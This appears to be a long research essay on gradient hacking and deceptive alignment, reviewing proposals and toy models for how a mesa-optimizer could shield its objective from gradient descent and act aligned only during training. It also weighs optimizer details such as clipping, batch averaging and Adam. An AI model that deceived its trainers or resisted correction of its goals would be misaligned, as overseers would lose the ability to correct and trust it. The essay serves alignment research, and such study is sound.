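In a 2021 account for EleutherAI, Leo Gao described an attempt to build a gradient hacker by hand. The design has an honest subnetwork, which works on the base objective, and a malicious subnetwork, which learns a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is a supervised learning task made from the model's ordinary inputs. For example, if the inputs are scientific papers, one function could extract the body of each paper and another the abstract, and the malicious subnetwork would learn to summarize. An enforcement mechanism spoils the honest subnetwork's output whenever the summaries are bad. Gao's account is mostly about how to keep this mechanism in place.

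The design is meant to ensure that training can stop the damage only by making the malicious subnetwork better at its own task. This requires the functions that produce the task, the measure of success and the enforcement mechanism to stay fixed. Otherwise, Gao says, the mesa-objective will drift towards something easier, eventually a constant, and training will disable the enforcement. Cutting the enforcement mechanism off from the gradient would not solve this, because the malicious subnetwork can learn only from gradients that pass through that mechanism.

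Gao considers several kinds of protection:

- The design could use a fixed part of the architecture. An attention layer passes on a "value" according to how well a "query" matches a "key", so the honest output could be the value, the malicious subnetwork's prediction the query and its target the key. This needs queries and keys of unit length, which not every architecture provides.
- Something could block the gradient, such as a staircase function or rounding error.
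- Another component could depend on the protected part and so hold it in place. Gao thought this unstable, because that component might prefer a different setting.
- Multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero protects it completely, but also stops it from affecting anything.

None of these gave the group a working example.

The two-weight circuit suggests that the enforcement is a little less fragile than Gao feared. Let a be the strength of the enforcement and b the malicious subnetwork's distance from its mesa-objective, so that the loss is (ab)²/2 as before. If a starts much larger than b, gradient descent brings b almost to zero and leaves a nearly intact, so it trains the subnetwork to satisfy the mesa-objective without removing the enforcement.

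But this only works if the target is fixed and the subnetwork can do the task perfectly. If the target is also a trainable parameter, it receives an equal and opposite gradient, and the subnetwork and the target meet halfway. If the subnetwork makes errors, the enforcement keeps raising the loss, so gradient descent gradually weakens it. With a remaining error of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the enforcement strength a halves about every 700 steps. No network summarizes a paper in exactly the words of its abstract, so Gao was right to be pessimistic about summarization.

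In a later EleutherAI post, Gao wrote about some confusions in picturing an agent that intentionally modifies the loss landscape of the larger network around it.

### Two copies instead of one

A commenter on Gao's account suggested protecting the malicious logic with redundancy. If two separate pieces of logic each make the model produce the mesa-optimizer's target output, changing a single weight in one piece doesn't change the output, because the other piece still works. The gradient for every weight in both pieces should then be close to zero.

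Gao objected that gradient descent doesn't change one weight at a time. The commenter replied that a weight's entry in the gradient is still zero if changing that weight alone would not affect the loss. The commenter was right, because gradient descent doesn't change any weights if every entry in the gradient is zero.

Gao then gave a proof that the derivatives can't all be zero. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two copies, and let C(f₁, f₂) be a function that combines them. If neither copy is to receive a gradient while they agree, both partial derivatives of C must be zero wherever f₁ = f₂. Now define g(x) = C(x, x). By the chain rule,

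g′(x) = ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 0

for every x, so g is constant. The combined output is then the same whatever the two copies agree on, which means that they have no influence on the model.

The proof only works if C is smooth where the copies agree. The function min(f₁, f₂), which Gao had asked the commenter about, has a corner at every such point, so the proof doesn't cover it. But it still offers no protection, because backpropagation passes the gradient to one of the copies or splits it between them.

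The commenter answered that the proposal had no dedicated combining function. Each piece would ruin a different activation that the model needs. In a network that tells cats from dogs, for example, one piece might make the network falsely detect whiskers and the other a cat's eyes. Either error would be enough to make the network call a dog a cat.

I don't think this answer gets around the proof, because everything between the two copies and the loss is a function of their outputs, even if no part of the network is dedicated to combining them. The proof's weak point is that Gao requires zero slopes at every value the copies might share, while the commenter needs them only at the values the copies actually take.

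Suppose f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly each piece makes the model fail, and let the loss be f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂. The loss equals 1 if either piece is fully on. Its slope is 1 − f₂ with respect to f₁ and 1 − f₁ with respect to f₂. When both pieces are fully on, both slopes are zero, so redundancy can leave a badly failing model with no gradient to correct the failure.

Keeping two copies can't hide a mesa-optimizer from gradient descent for long. If both pieces slip from 1 to 0.99, the slope of the loss for each is 0.01, and with a learning rate of 0.1 their distance from 1 grows by 10% at every step. Both fall to 0.5 after about 40 steps. The pair could last only if the loss were flat for some distance around them, which would protect a single copy just as well.

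A reader of *Thoughts on gradient hacking* asked where two copies would come from, since the second seems useless unless someone designed it. One reply was that both subnetworks might do general reasoning, and so help to lower the loss until late in training. Another comment countered that the rest of the network would come to rely on whichever subnetwork was slightly better.

### A formal definition and some toy models

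In *Challenge: construct a Gradient Hacker*, Larsen and Kwa (2023) tried to make the problem precise by asking for a fixed dataset, a parameter setting θ_g, and a network that takes its own weights as extra inputs. Training minimizes squared error in infinitely small steps. θ_g must not be the best available setting, but training must return to it from every starting point within some small distance. At each of those starting points, some of the network's activations, averaged over the dataset, must equal the gradient.

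One commenter suggested taking an ordinary local minimum and adding a layer that computes the gradient but connects to nothing. The weights in that layer would not affect the loss, so training would not return them to θ_g after a disturbance. Larsen ruled out disconnected layers anyway.

If the layer is connected, a different problem arises. A network that computes its own gradient has to compute its error, which requires the correct answer. Gradient descent can then strengthen the route from the correct answer to the output, so that the model learns to predict well. Another commenter proposed a network with every weight at zero, which receives no gradient through its layers. Larsen replied that, for most datasets, the weights would not return to zero after a small disturbance. None of these attempts met the definition.

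A success might not have shown much, because a network could satisfy the conditions by having a local minimum and calculating the gradient accurately, even if the calculation had nothing to do with the minimum. The requirement to return to a single point is also very strict. In an ordinary ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so there is always a line of equivalent settings. Stephen Fowler, a commenter, proposed requiring a return to the same function instead.

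A toy experiment from 2020 shows how an obstacle to gradient descent can grow without anything like a mesa-optimizer. A programmer minimized

L = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼsⱼ(x)

where each sⱼ is a repeating pattern of hills made from a few random sine waves, and ε is 0.0025. The first term rewards moving along x₀. Each of the other sixteen coordinates controls the height of one pattern. If a pattern's ridges happen to push the parameters along its own coordinate, the pattern gets taller and pushes harder.

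For about 2,500 steps x₀ rose steadily. Then some of the patterns began to reinforce themselves, and by step 4,000 the parameters were stuck in a valley. The programmer agreed that the model was contrived, since the feedback is built into the loss. A reader reproduced the effect with just one pattern and a larger ε, which suggests that the parameters may have caught on a ridge without any competition between patterns. The experiment also used fixed-length steps with added noise, and it had no network or dataset. It is evidence that gradient descent can get trapped in a self-reinforcing way, but not that a circuit could cause this to happen.

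In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Quintin Pope used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a network failed to learn a sine function. Meta-learning adjusts a network's starting weights according to what happens when it trains from them. Readers asked whether the network would have learned the function if it had trained for more than 70 steps. A forum post, *Random alignment-related idea*, suggests meta-training a circuit to resist updates in many different architectures and then studying how it works, but this remains a proposal.

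People who set a network's weights themselves can make some of them stop updating. Another forum post, "An ML paper on data stealing provides a construction for 'gradient hacking'", is about a paper whose method stores one training example and then freezes the weights. A commenter who had skimmed the paper doubted that this method was relevant to gradient hacking. In both that construction and Pope's experiment, someone outside the network chose the weights, whereas a mesa-optimizer would have to get such weights from the same gradient descent it was trying to resist.

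### Resisting supervised fine-tuning

More recent work examines whether a model could resist supervised fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), which evaluators use to bring out abilities a model might be hiding. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* reports that Hubinger considers gradient hacking the main reason this fine-tuning might fail. The paper treats "boring failures", such as fine-tuning that needs too many examples, as a greater concern.

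*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would find gradient hacking hard. A gradient hacker can act only through the model's internal activations and outputs, while researchers trying to make a model resistant to tampering can also choose its weights, data and optimizer. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning still overcame the tamper-resistance method the post discusses, so a gradient hacker should do worse.

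This is a sensible argument that doesn't require defining a mesa-optimizer, but it depends on the researchers' methods being good. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried something close to Hubinger's original check in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, where they engineered models to break down under harmful fine-tuning. The post also concedes that a mesa-optimizer might emerge earlier in training, whereas researchers usually add tamper resistance afterwards, and that there is no evidence that gradient hacking has ever happened in a real model.

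The comparison covers a model that must keep giving wrong answers while training pushes it towards right ones. Its loss stays high while it resists successfully, so there is always a gradient against the resistance. A model that gives the right answers and keeps its objective has an easier task.

Such a model might even influence its updates without failing. Ngo suggests that an agent could produce the same behavior either by working out early what its goal requires and storing the answer, or by reasoning from the goal just before it acts. Gradients tend to weaken as they are backpropagated over a long sequence, so reasoning just before acting might reinforce the goal more. Similarly, the two-weight circuit has the same output at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) but different slopes at those points.

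Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing a model's inputs and outputs cannot certify how it will behave after gradient updates. The problem persisted across different step sizes and over hundreds of updates, and larger models could conceal more misalignment. This supports the mathematical part of Ngo's suggestion, since models that behave the same can respond differently to training. It doesn't show that a model could choose the arrangement that protects its goal. If two arrangements have the same loss, the loss doesn't push gradient descent toward either one.

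## Mesa-optimizers that cost no training loss

During training, a deceptively aligned model can produce the same outputs as a model with the intended objective. The loss depends only on the outputs, so nothing in it pushes the parameters from one model towards the other.

The chain rule shows where the gradient goes missing. Let m be one of the parameters that store the mesa-objective, and y the model's prediction. Then

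∂L/∂m = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂m

The gradient of the loss L with respect to a mesa-objective m is ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂m, where y is the model's prediction. When a mesa-objective causes errors, both factors are nonzero. In a deceptively aligned model, ∂L/∂y is usually nonzero too, because even a very good model mispredicts many tokens. But ∂y/∂m is zero, because the model would make the same prediction if its objective were slightly different, so backpropagation correctly assigns no credit to m. For example, a model whose objective is to make paperclips later predicts the next token as well as it can, and so does one whose objective is to collect stamps.

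In a real network ∂y/∂m would probably be small rather than exactly zero, but a small gradient doesn't necessarily favour alignment. Suppose the model pursues its own objective on a fraction 1/(1 + eˢ) of training examples, where s measures how strongly it prefers to wait. Each lapse adds 1 to the loss. At s = 5 the model lapses on 0.67% of examples, and the slope of the loss with respect to s is about −0.0066. At s = 10 the figures are 0.0045% and about −0.000045. Because the slope is negative, gradient descent raises s, which makes lapses rarer. Changing the objective could also remove the lapses, but the gradient for that change shrinks as lapses become rarer, as it did for rare errors in the two-weight circuit.

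### How an objective crystallizes

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues described how a model might reach this state. Early in training, the mesa-optimizer's objective is only a rough stand-in for the base objective. As the network learns more about the base objective, that information can either correct the mesa-objective itself, which they call internalization, or go into the mesa-optimizer's beliefs about the world, including its beliefs about what training rewards.

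A mesa-optimizer with accurate beliefs and an uncorrected objective may pursue both its own objective and the training objective for a while. Once it cooperates fully with training, its own objective hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little selection pressure on that objective. Hubinger and colleagues say the objective then crystallizes, but they make exceptions for random drift and for implicit penalties on computing time and description length (the amount of information needed to specify the model), so a crystallized objective may still change. They also require the objective to extend across parameter updates, because a model that cares only about the current example gains nothing by waiting.

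A reader of an online version of this argument asked why training would settle on deception instead of correcting the mesa-optimizer's objective. The reader argued that while the model pursues both objectives, it scores worse than a model that pursues only the base objective, and that the mesa-optimizer can't shield its objective because SGD updates essentially every parameter. If the claim was only that deception *can* happen, the reader didn't find it very interesting.

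The two-weight circuit gives a partial answer. Let d be the distance between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and let a be how strongly the mesa-objective affects the model's outputs in training. If the resulting error is ad, the loss is (ad)²/2, and gradient descent can lower it by shrinking either number. As before, if one number starts much smaller than the other, gradient descent brings the smaller one almost to zero and hardly changes the larger one. The model therefore ends up aligned if d is the smaller (internalization), but if a is the smaller, it keeps its misaligned objective and only stops acting on it in training.

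SGD can therefore update every parameter and still leave the objective nearly as wrong as it was. The example can't show which outcome is more likely, because the starting values depend on how a network represents its objective. It also makes deception look easier than it is, because an objective that influences nothing would satisfy the equation, while a deceptively aligned model needs one that stops affecting its outputs during training but still guides them afterwards.

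### Proxies, pointers and long-term goals

A reply on the thread linked to a later talk by Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which makes the case that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. Hubinger assumes that training is so hard and varied that a model can't score well without fully understanding what the trainers want. Three kinds of model would then score equally well:

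- An internally aligned model has the training objective built in as its own.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the objective, such as "whatever this person wants", and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model wants something else and does what training rewards for the sake of what it can get later.

Hubinger first considers the case where the outcome depends heavily on the path training takes. Early in training, the network has crude proxies for the objective. In one video game experiment, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Improving the proxies and improving the network's knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so Hubinger expects gradient descent to improve the two together. Eventually the network knows more about the training objective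 than its proxies reflect, which Hubinger calls an overhang. Any change that lets the network act on what it already knows will then lower the loss.

Replacing the proxies with a pointer would do this, but pointers are easy to get slightly wrong. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother will usually be right, but if it sees a human first, learning more about mothers won't change its attachment. Each such mistake lowers performance, so Hubinger expects a long series of corrections before the pointer is accurate.

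Gradient descent could instead turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. If a model wants coins in the long term and understands that it is in training, it will use everything it knows about the training objective to perform well, because that lets it get coins later. Hubinger thinks changing the proxies this way is a short and simple modification. Afterwards, the model performs equally well whatever its goal is, so gradient descent stops changing the goal, "except for regularization updates".

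The loss rises while the model pursues both objectives, and gradient descent corrects this, but in Hubinger's account the easiest correction is to extend the goal's time horizon rather than change its content. The weak point is that Hubinger compares the two corrections by describing them in English. "Make the goal long-term" is a short phrase, but it might require a large change to the parameters of a network that has never represented anything beyond the current example.

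Hubinger also says that the argument needs a fairly complex training objective. If the objective is just to predict the world, gradient descent might easily make prediction itself the network's goal, and then there would be no overhang to resolve. When an audience member asked about GPT-3, Hubinger guessed that pre-training (the initial stage of learning to predict text) would not make future language models deceptive either, but was not very confident because prediction can still be quite complex. Hubinger was more worried about later training on human feedback, where the objective might be something like maximizing human approval. Hubinger, the best-known proponent of the deceptive alignment argument, therefore leans towards Millidge's conclusion about self-supervised learning, but for a completely different reason.

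### Simplicity and counting

The rest of the talk considers the case where the path hardly matters and training nearly always ends at the simplest model that fits the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view but thought the evidence was mixed. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, which suggests that the path matters. But networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then converge on exactly the right algorithm. Hubinger also cited experiments in which gradient descent found particular solutions about as often as they appeared among randomly sampled weights that performed well.

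If the path training takes doesn't affect which model it produces, a counting argument seems to favour deception. There is essentially one way for a model to have exactly the training objective as its goal, and there are several ways to have a goal that refers to that objective. But almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to act aligned during training, so there are far more deceptive models than aligned ones.

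Hubinger makes this more precise by splitting a model into its knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its objective. All three kinds of model need much the same knowledge and search procedure, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the objective. A simplicity prior weights each model in proportion to 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits needed to describe it. If the training objective takes 300 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 50, the prior favours the deceptive model by a factor of 2²⁵⁰. A more complex training objective would increase that factor.

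The same formula gives the opposite result if the training objective is simple. If "predict the next token" takes 30 bits, the formula favours the model that just predicts by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from Hubinger's argument.

Critics reply that counting arguments would also predict, wrongly, that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a classifier has to label 100 new images as cats or dogs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. For every way of labelling them, there is a function that also fits the training data perfectly, so if we counted functions, we would expect networks to do no better than chance on new images. They do far better because training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits. There is also no reason to think it is equally likely to produce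 every goal. Hubinger's version in bits avoids this objection by giving simple functions more weight, but it assumes that networks more readily learn things that have shorter descriptions in English or computer code.

Another objection concerns the split into three parts. To perform well, a deceptively aligned model has to represent the training objective in its knowledge of the world, and its search procedure has to be able to find that representation. An aligned model could use the same representation and the same way of finding it. Both models would then contain most of the 300 bits, so the gap between them would be much smaller and would depend on whether a pointer takes more information than a simple goal plus the reasoning that leads from it to cooperation.

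### Planning in a pure predictor

Before that talk, Steven Byrnes had argued in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that a model trained only on prediction would probably not try to manipulate the world. Byrnes thinks such a model could still be a mesa-optimizer. It might well search through ways of processing its data and use the one that scores best on some internal criterion, and that criterion might be an imperfect proxy for accuracy. Byrnes considers this just an imperfect heuristic that will make bad predictions on unfamiliar data until gradient descent fixes it, which Byrnes calls "a capability problem, not a safety problem".

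Byrnes is concerned about a model that performs a step of its computation because of the effects that step will have on the outside world. In Byrnes's sense, training incentivizes a behaviour if doing a little of it improves the model's score and doing more improves the score further. Planning in a reinforcement learning agent fits this definition, because a slightly better planner earns slightly more reward. Byrnes sees no such gradual improvement in prediction. The next word of a training text already exists, so a model that takes a little account of its effects on the world doesn't predict that word any better. Byrnes called this a hunch, and agreed that a deceptive model would do well on the objective if one "magically appeared".

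Hubinger replied in the comments that deception didn't need this kind of incentive. He said training might produce a deceptive model because it was simpler, even if nothing selected for deception itself.

Byrnes found this plausible for robots. A robot that manufactures things has to plan in the real world anyway, since it must deal with suppliers and repair itself. The simplest model that performs well might combine that planning ability with some trivial goal, such as making all its camera pixels white. But predicting text doesn't require real-world planning, so a predictor without that ability would do just as well and be simpler. Byrnes then raised the possible objection that real-world planning might come with abilities that prediction needs, such as building models and searching over strategies, rather than being a separate component that adds complexity. Hubinger said this was basically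 the objection.

The disagreement is therefore about how much a good text predictor would need to add to plan over the consequences of its own outputs. It already has most of what it needs, because text is full of people making plans, and a model that predicts text well has to predict what those people will do. But a circuit that predicts a character's plan takes the character's goals and options as inputs. To plan for the network itself, the circuit would need the network to have its own goal, the possible next tokens as options, and some estimate of what each token would cause in the world.

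Interpretability research could in principle settle how much extra machinery this takes. Researchers would need to find the circuits that a purely pre-trained model uses to predict people's plans, then measure how many parameters they must change to make those circuits choose the model's own tokens by their later effects. The fewer parameters they must change, the more the result would support Hubinger over Byrnes. Prediction scores can't settle the question because both kinds of network make the same predictions.

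Simplicity also isn't enough if gradient descent can't reach the simple model. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that pre-training can't reach a deceptive model, because deception requires both long-term goals and situational awareness, meaning that the model understands it is in training. Each is useful for deception only if the model already has the other, and gradient descent computes the slope for each separately.

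Suppose g measures how long-term the model's goals are, s measures its situational awareness, and a unit of either raises the loss by c because it worsens predictions. If deception lowers the loss by gs, the total change in loss is c(g + s) − gs. The slope for g is c − s, and the slope for s is c − g. With c = 0.1, gradient descent lowers both g and s when they start below 0.1 and raises both when they start above it. This creates a barrier, but not a very secure one. Hubinger points out that a language model has to learn a lot about machine learning just to predict papers on the subject. If that knowledge brings some situational awareness with it, s can rise above 0.1 even while g is low, and gradient descent will then start to make the model's goals more long-term.

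Wheaton has a better argument about time horizons. Waiting is worthwhile only if the model cares more about what happens after training than during it, and pre-training is very long. A goal with a slightly longer horizon gives the model no reason to wait, and it competes with predicting the current token. The benefit would then be something like s·max(0, g − T), where T is the horizon at which waiting becomes worthwhile. Below T, the slope for g is c, however much situational awareness the model has. This argument is about whether a deceptive model can form. If one did form with g above T, the slope for g would be c − s, so gradient descent would keep g above T as long as s was greater than c.

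### An agent whose only job is to agree

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a system that learns to predict human behaviour would be very unlikely to take control of humanity. They reason that no human has ever done this, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of one. A critic objected that nobody knows what people would do if they suddenly had enough power to do this. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including a version of the deceptive alignment argument adapted to imitation.

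First, they deny that an agent inside a predictor would come to believe it was running on a computer on Earth and could affect the future. In training, nothing the agent does has any visible effect outside the network's computation, which ends before the next update. The belief that its choices affect only this computation accounts for everything it has experienced. This remains true even if the agent understands the outside world well enough to predict people, because a model of the world doesn't by itself specify which events in it are the agent's actions. The agent would need extra information to identify them, and that information wouldn't improve its predictions. This supports Byrnes's view that real-world planning adds complexity, though the argument is conceptual and isn't based on measurements of any network.

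Cohen and Hutter's other argument applies even if a deceptive model has already formed. Such a model must contain a part that computes what a human would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the deceptive agent's only useful function is to make sure that the subimitator runs and to approve its output. Because the agent always approves, a constant would work equally well. They therefore expect training to replace the agent with a constant, even after its objective has crystallized.

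It's less clear what would replace the agent with the constant. If they give the same output on every training example, they have the same training loss. Cohen and Hutter say that any common inductive bias (a tendency of training to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well) would favour the constant. That may be true, but the replacement would then depend on forces such as weight decay, not on credit assignment.

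They also suggest that the network could put the agent's parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions that the subimitator misses. This would lower the training loss, so gradient descent could favor it. Suppose the model's remaining error on an example is e, h is an activation inside the agent, and a connection of strength v adds vh to the prediction. The loss is then (e − vh)²/2. At v = 0 its slope with respect to v is −eh, so if h is correlated with the error across the training data, gradient descent will strengthen the connection. The parameters that produce h have no gradient while v is zero. Once v moves from zero, they receive a gradient that pushes h towards predicting the error better, whatever h was doing for the agent.

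So gradient descent can repurpose a mesa-optimizer's parameters for something more useful even if the mesa-optimizer adds no training loss. This is the best reason to think that gradient descent itself might make claim C true. Such repurposing requires the mesa-optimizer's activations to carry some information about the remaining errors, and a connection through which that information can reach the output. Both seem likely in a large network, but gradient descent could also use the activations without damaging the mesa-optimizer much. Training might even improve the mesa-optimizer's knowledge and leave its objective unchanged.

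The subimitator and the agent might also share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify the subject of an image and the artist of an audio recording. If the audio examples stop, further training on images gradually ruins its ability to recognize artists. They expect the agent's ability to decide whether to cooperate to degrade in the same way once it always decides to cooperate. The comparison isn't exact, because the deceptive agent's decision still determines the output at every step, so a change that broke it could raise the loss. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive, and they put less weight on it than on arguments that don't depend on the network's architecture.

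### Text prediction never reaches perfect loss

Competition for parameters matters only if the model still has something to learn. In his exchange with Ngo, Hubinger was thinking mainly of a deceptive model with essentially perfect loss. For text, perfect loss is not zero. If p is the true distribution of the next token in some context and q is the model's prediction, the average loss is

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

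H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal predictor. For a report of a fair coin toss, it is about 0.69. KL(p‖q) is the extra loss from using q instead of p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A model has perfect loss when KL(p‖q) is zero in every context that can occur.

This is practically impossible for a model trained on text. Some documents list large numbers followed by their prime factors, so a perfect predictor would have to factor those numbers. Others record the moves of the best chess programs, so it would also have to work out what those programs would play. Large text datasets contain many cases like these, and a model of any realistic size will always make some errors that a better use of its parameters would reduce.

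The no-gradient objection doesn't depend on perfect loss, but at perfect loss it would apply to the whole network. Every parameter would have an average gradient of zero, so only noise, drift and regularization could change a mesa-optimizer's objective. In a model that is still learning, the parameters keep changing, and an objective that shares parameters with useful computations will change too. This would not necessarily make the model aligned. If almost any long-term goal leads to the same behaviour in training, the objective is likely to change into another misaligned one.

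The need for extra computation is a more direct threat. Hubinger concedes that deceptive models are slower, because they have to reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should do what training rewards, while an internally aligned model can start on the task immediately. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, does a fixed amount of computation per token, so computation used for this reasoning isn't available for prediction. As long as better predictions are possible, that raises the loss relative to an equally capable model that skips the reasoning. The increase could be tiny, since the conclusion is always the same and the network might store it. Trainers could penalize computation to increase the pressure, but *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* doubts that this strategy would work, because the resulting models would not be competitive.

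Training also doesn't necessarily find the settings with the lowest loss. Developers often stop training early to save computing power. A small network can reach a lower loss by learning from a larger network's output probabilities than by training on the data directly, so direct training evidently misses better settings. A critic of Hubinger's reasoning used these examples to argue that loss only loosely constrains the result of training, and that nobody can infer which algorithm SGD will produce by imagining algorithms and comparing their losses.

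Hubinger argued in defence that SGD selects for a combination of low loss and inductive bias, so it makes sense to hold the loss fixed and ask which model the biases favour. The critic claimed not to know even that much about SGD. If the critic is right, this uncertainty counts against confident predictions on both sides. A deceptive model might not appear even if it would lower the loss, and a useless agent might persist throughout training even if replacing it would lower the loss.

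### Motives that training behaviour cannot separate

Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, from December 2025, starts from the principle that AIs will tend to have motivations that produce the behaviour that gets those motivations selected. This is close to Byrnes's idea of an incentive, but it doesn't require a smooth path. The principle is satisfied by a desire to score well in training, a long-term goal that the model serves by performing well in training, or a patchwork of narrower drives that happens to produce the right behaviour.

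A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasizes that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important possibility, that an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. Selection on behaviour rules out motivations that perform badly, but choosing among the rest requires assumptions about which motivations training tends to produce in the first place. The model offers no better evidence for those assumptions than Hubinger or Byrnes had.

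*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes one such assumption, that language models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a pre-trained model's goals would mostly be those of the characters it simulates. Some of those characters scheme, because people in novels and news reports do. Simulating them accurately lowers the loss on that text, so gradient descent will strengthen the circuits that simulate them.

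Unlike a mesa-optimizer that runs the whole network, a simulated schemer has no influence while the model is predicting a cookery book. But developers rarely stop at training a model to predict. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive model. The agent starts with the predictor's tendencies, and the reward then determines which ones grow stronger.

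## How real training differs from ideal gradient descent

Millidge's argument is strongest for idealized gradient descent. The programs that train language models estimate gradients from samples, cap large ones, rescale and round them, and shrink the weights slightly at every step. Some of these departures from the ideal could protect an unwanted circuit by weakening the correction it receives. Others might erode a mesa-optimizer that makes no errors, which credit assignment can't do, because they move weights even where the loss is flat.

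In the Conjecture post, Millidge names four departures from ideal gradient descent that might help a gradient hacker: gradient clipping, averaging over a batch, regions where the loss is badly conditioned, and parts of the network that block gradients. He expects that developers could detect a hacker exploiting any of these, except perhaps averaging, without interpreting the network's circuits.

### Clipping and averaging

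Clipping limits the size of an update. In the usual version, if the length of the whole gradient, ‖∇L‖, exceeds a limit c, the program multiplies every entry by c/‖∇L‖, which keeps the update's direction. Millidge suggests that a gradient hacker could make its weights so large that clipped updates would take a very long time to change them, but clipping would shrink the updates to all other circuits by the same factor.

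Large weights don't protect a circuit well anyway. If the two-weight circuit has a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, its error is 1, and changing b by 0.001 removes that error. For the protection to work, every weight on the route would have to be large, and then the circuit's signal would be enormous unless something rescaled it.

Clipping treats batches unequally because it shrinks only gradients longer than a set limit. Suppose an error turns up in one batch in 1,000 and gives that batch a gradient of length 50, while the other batches stay below a limit of 1. Clipping then cuts the average push against the error by a factor of 50, so a circuit with rare but severe errors would last longer. Large batches remove most of this advantage. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash trains on batches of 75.5 million tokens for most of its run. An error on one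 token in a million would occur about 75 times in each batch, so it wouldn't give any one batch an unusually large gradient. Some recent training runs don't use clipping, including those in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026).

Millidge proposes treating repeated clipping of the same parameters as a warning sign. This pattern could appear if training capped each entry of the gradient separately. When training clips the gradient by its overall norm, a log of the clipping doesn't show which parameters are responsible.

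Millidge worries that a circuit could raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so that averaging over the batch cancels these effects in the gradient. If they cancel over the whole dataset, gradient descent on the whole dataset wouldn't correct the circuit either. The circuit then has no first-order effect on the average loss, so it falls under claim C. If the effects cancel in one batch by chance, they probably won't cancel in the next.

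For averaging to protect the harm, the effects also have to cancel for every parameter. Suppose a circuit sends a signal h = u + vf, where f is a feature of the input that equals 1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half. Increasing h lowers the loss at a rate of 0.2 when f = 1 and raises it at the same rate when f = −1. The average slope of the loss with respect to u is zero, but the slope with respect to v is −0.2 on every example. Gradient descent therefore raises v, which strengthens the signal where it helps and weakens it where it harms.

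Millidge is right that a circuit with no net cost would be hard to detect. Averaging just isn't the reason it survives.

### Badly conditioned regions, Adam and Muon

A loss is badly conditioned when it curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so progress is slow along the gentle ones. If the curvature is 200 in one direction and 0.0002 in another, the learning rate can't exceed 0.01, and halving an error in the gentle direction takes about 350,000 steps.

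Adam mostly fixes this when the curvature differs from parameter to parameter. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the recent gradient g and another of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Apart from a correction early in training, the step is −αm/(√v + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient g is the same at every step, m approaches g and √v approaches |g|, so the step is almost exactly α in size whether g is 1 or 0.000001. DeepSeek-V4 was trained with ε = 10⁻²⁰, so even a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁵ would produce a full-size step.

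If the gradient g is noisy, with a mean of μ and a much larger standard deviation σ, the average step is only about αμ/σ, and the rest of the movement is random. The average steps add up to more than the random movement after roughly (σ/μ)² steps, which is 10,000 steps if σ is 100 times μ and a million if it is 1,000 times μ.

The gradient from a rare error is less noisy when the batch is larger. Suppose an error occurs on one token in a million, and only the faulty circuit uses the weights involved. A batch of 75.5 million tokens contains about 75 such errors, give or take nine, so the gradient hardly varies from batch to batch and Adam takes nearly full steps. At DeepSeek-V4-Flash's learning rate of 0.00027, the two-weight circuit's error would fall from 1 to almost zero in about 3,700 steps. Plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 needed five million steps to halve it. If useful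 computations share the weights, their gradients add noise and slow the correction.

Adam also leaves less of a disconnected circuit behind. With starting weights of 2 and 0.5, plain gradient descent cut the connection and left the larger weight at about 1.92. If Adam's steps are all full-size, both weights fall by the same amount, so the larger one ends at about 1.5.

A circuit that made its own gradients noisier could weaken Adam's steady push against it, but the noise would also scramble the circuit. Noisier gradients raise v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which reduces the average step. Adam rescales the noise too, so the weights would wander. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 100,000 steps of pure noise move a weight by about 0.1, which is large next to typical weights of a few hundredths.

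According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, but a newer family that includes Muon has begun to replace it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. DeepSeek-V4's developers still used AdamW for some parameters, such as those that convert tokens into vectors and back.

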